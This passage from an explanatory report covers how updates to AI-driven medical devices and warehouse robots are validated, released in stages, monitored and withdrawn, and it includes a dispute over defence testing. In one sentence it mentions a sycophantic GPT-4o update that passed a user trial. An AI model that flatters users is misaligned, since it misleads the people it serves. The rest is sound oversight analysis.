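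The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception, requiring no new conformity assessment for changes that the provider defined and documented at the first one. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*. A provider might write "periodic retraining to improve accuracy" and claim that this covers almost any change.

#### Fibresolve

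Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version with a change plan in 2024. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe a second version that they developed under the plan. This version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity is missing, the software uses the first version instead.

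They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Minimum | Version 1 | Version 2 | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease correctly identified | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | −1.2 to +9.1 points |
| Share of other patients correctly ruled out | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | −0.5 to +3.7 points |

The plan also required evidence that neither figure had fallen by 10 points or more, and the second version passed easily. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. The published totals imply that the second version corrected eight errors and introduced two. The trial showed that the second version was not much worse than the first, but it did not show an improvement, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time if the versions were equally good.

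Some doubts remain even though the update stayed within the plan's limits. The ten-point allowance is generous, since it is nearly a quarter of the first version's 41%. The developers also reused the patients on whom they had validated the first version. None of these patients were in the training data, but developers who know the earlier results can still make choices that happen to suit them. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. An update can also pass a comparison with the old version while keeping all of its weaknesses, and here both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients whose lung capacity was well preserved.

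#### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for a different set of devices, 28 of 168 in 2024. Dabek and colleagues called the low use a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was deterring manufacturers.

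### Releasing an update in stages

Tests before release always miss something, so the robot firm should send each new detector to a few robots first. Suppose it had sent the first quantised detector, which missed 4.5% of people at dusk, to all 1,000 robots overnight. With 20 approaches per robot per day, a tenth of them at dusk, the fleet would have missed about 90 people at dusk on the first day, compared with about one if only ten robots had received the detector.

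The first ten robots need to work in the same range of conditions as the rest. If they are all in one brightly lit depot, nobody will find a problem that occurs only at dusk. Monitoring them only for a week in June will also miss problems that arise in December, when the afternoon shift goes home in the dark.

The firm should also keep the old detector running on other robots in the same depots during the same week. If it compared the new detector with last month's records, a difference could come from the weather or a busier warehouse. It should choose at random which robots get the new detector, because a depot manager worried about the new detector might put it on the robot in the quietest aisle.

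Missed detections are hard to find because a robot that doesn't detect a person has nothing to log. The firm can save the images and run the old detector on them overnight, then have someone check every person that only one detector found. This exposes new mistakes, but not the people both detectors miss. To find those, the firm can fit the first ten robots with a laser scanner that stops them when anything gets too close. The scanner records what the detector missed and protects people during the trial.

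### Incident reports and withdrawal

Incident reports can come from the whole fleet, but many incidents go unreported. A worker who steps out of the way of a robot that should have stopped may just carry on working. Each report should include the robot's software version, and the firm needs to know how many approaches each version has made, because five incidents in 10,000 approaches would be a much worse record than five in a million.

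Reports are particularly poor at revealing slow decline. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, notes that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation because such degradation isn't a reportable event. Likewise, no customer will notice if the robot's miss rate rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The firm has to look for such changes itself by checking a sample of recordings from every depot.

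The firm should also decide before the release which results will make it withdraw an update. Ten robots make about 1,400 approaches in a week, so a detector that misses 0.2% of people would miss about three. If the firm withdraws the update at seven misses, and misses are independent, it has a 2.4% chance of withdrawing a detector that good and an almost 99% chance of withdrawing one that misses 1% of people. It should withdraw the update after a single collision with a person.

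#### A tested way back

A withdrawal limit is useful only if the firm can restore the last signed-off version, including its settings. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they have criteria or a plan for returning to an earlier version, and how they will check critical functions such as alarms after an update.

The robot firm can't return to the prototype's detector, because it doesn't fit on the cheaper chip. Until a production detector has been signed off, the only safe response to a fault is to park the robots. Later, an update might change the format of the settings file so that the previous detector can't read it. A robot that is out of wireless range won't receive the order to revert to the previous detector, so it should park itself if it loses contact for too long.

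The engineers therefore need to practise restoring the old version on real robots, time it, and test the brakes afterwards. They should also check what else the old version brings back, since restoring it will reopen any security flaw that the update fixed.

### What monitoring can't do

Monitoring works well for common failures and badly for rare ones:

| True failure rate | Chance that ten robots have at least one failure in a week | Failures in a fleet of 1,000 |
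|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 approaches | Almost 100% | 200 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 20 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.4% | One every five days |
| 1 in 7.3 million | 0.02% | One a year |

Suppose a fault makes the robot hit someone at full speed once in 100,000 approaches. The fault would almost certainly get through the staged release, and the full fleet would then hit someone every five days. Monitoring would reveal the fault only after it had injured people. A shared fault could be worse, because it might affect hundreds of robots before anyone could react to the first report.

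Counting near misses, such as late stops, can give the firm an earlier warning of some faults, but a robot whose software freezes may have no near misses before it hits someone.

Monitoring also can't replace a missing pre-release test. It covers only what someone has decided to measure, which is how the sycophantic GPT-4o update passed a trial with real users. If the firm skips the dusk test with a padded dummy, monitoring can show whether the robot stops at dusk only by exposing its customers' employees to the risk.

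### The dispute over speed in defence

In defence, the disagreement is about how much learning in the field can replace testing beforehand. In *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), the National Research Council examined weapons the Pentagon buys in stages, adding capabilities to versions already in use. The Council considered a full operational test at every stage unrealistic and would keep such tests for major upgrades and major new capabilities or subsystems. Between full tests, the Pentagon would rely on smaller but more realistic tests, field experience and the judgement of engineers and users. The main purpose of testing would be to learn about a system and improve it.

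The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, went further in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), requested by Congress. It called for continuously developing and testing systems and assessing what adversaries can do. The board argued that much of what is learned about a system's performance comes after formal testing ends, and that adversaries are improving too quickly for testing to be tied mainly to purchases. For example, a drone that passed its test against last year's jammers may fail against newer ones.

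The case for keeping formal operational tests is that they find failures other tests miss. The 2006 panel reported that systems typically ran two to four times longer before their first failure in developmental tests than in operational ones. It also cited a 2000 finding that 80% of recent Army systems reaching operational testing had not achieved even half their required reliability. Officials under pressure to meet budgets and deadlines tend to choose tests in which a system will do well. But the panel observed that the Pentagon had rarely cancelled a critical system solely because of test results, so a formal test may reveal a system's weaknesses without leading to its cancellation.

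Since then, the Pentagon has cut back DOT&E, the office that oversees operational tests. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the significant reduction in a memo of 27 May 2025, as Everstine reported in *Hegseth Memo Targets Pentagon Test And Evaluation Office*. A smaller office may delay programmes less, but the advocates of continuous testing didn't propose reducing supervision. The National Research Council called adequate oversight critical in a more flexible system, and the Defense Science Board listed a trained test workforce among its approach's needs.

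#### Project Agincourt

In September 2026 Hegseth set up Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic weapons. It connects robotics companies directly with military units and is due to lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to MeriTalk, Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in larger numbers and which it drops. They promised that the new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", but didn't say in the letter when operational testing would begin.

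This approach has advantages. Soldiers will find problems that engineers on a test range wouldn't think of, and a weapon that performs badly may lose its funding, which rarely happened under the old system. The letter also notes that commanders in Europe and the Pacific may need different equipment.

But combat is a poor way to test a drone. A unit may use a drone only a few times and have nothing to compare it with, and a drone that crashes may leave no record of why. Units may also report their successes more carefully than their failures. Rare failures are again the biggest problem. If a drone attacks the wrong target once in 500 missions on average, there is about a 90% chance that it won't do so in 50 missions.

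The figures date from 2006. They support realistic testing, but they don't show that exercises and combat can replace a test before soldiers depend on a weapon. Project Agincourt is too new to have produced evidence either way. The Pentagon could reasonably use exercises and combat results to choose between weapons that have already passed independent safety tests, and to decide what to test next. Directive 3000.09 already requires the services to monitor autonomous weapons for changes that call for more testing.

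### A change plan for the robot's detector

Suppose the production robot has passed its 628 approaches, and its detector misses about 0.2% of people in each kind of light. The safety manager could then sign a plan like this:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Changes covered | Retraining the same detector on images from the approved camera, and quantising it again at the same precision |
| Changes not covered | A new camera, chip, precision, detector design, top speed or task, learning on the robot itself, and depots outside the recorded operating conditions |
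| Test recordings | At least 1,500 approaches each by day, at dusk and at night. None come from the training data, and a third are new for each release |
| Missed people | In each kind of light, the upper 95% bound on the increase since the signed-off build is at most 0.5 percentage points. Someone reviews every new miss |
| False stops | At most 10% more than the signed-off build |
| Braking | At most 50 milliseconds slower than the signed-off build, on a hot, busy chip |
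| Physical trials | 60 approaches with a padded dummy, 20 in each kind of light, without a failure |
| Failed build | The firm records the failure and doesn't release the build. After three failures in a row, it suspends the plan |
| Release | Ten robots with laser scanners for a week, then 100 robots for a week, then the whole fleet |
| Withdrawal | After seven confirmed misses on the first ten robots, or one collision with a person anywhere, every robot with the new build parks within ten minutes. It restarts only with the last approved build |
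| Way back | Before each release, engineers restore the last approved build on two robots and test their brakes |
| Expiry | After a year or six releases, the firm repeats the 628 approaches |

The limit on missed people leaves some margin within the original sign-off. If a detector misses 0.7% of people, 0.3 percentage points remain for cases where the robot detects a person but brakes too late.

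The engineers can estimate the upper bound from the paired recordings:

upper bound ≈ (*b* − *c* + 1.645 × √(*b* + *c*)) / *n*

Here *b* is the number of people only the new detector missed, *c* is the number only the signed-off detector missed, and *n* is the number of recordings. If *b* and *c* are both 3 in 1,500 recordings, the bound is about 0.27 points, and the new detector passes. If *b* and *c* were both 1 in 400 recordings, the bound would be 0.58 points, and the new detector would fail even though it missed no more people than the signed-off one. The formula is rough when so few results change, so the firm should use an exact method for the decision.

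The plan wouldn't have covered the first quantised detector, because that change lowered the precision. The detector would also have exceeded the limit on people missed at dusk.

The rule about repeated failures stops the engineers from submitting build after build until one passes by luck. If each of ten bad builds had a 5% chance of passing, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. The safety manager should therefore see the failed builds as well as the one the engineers want to release.
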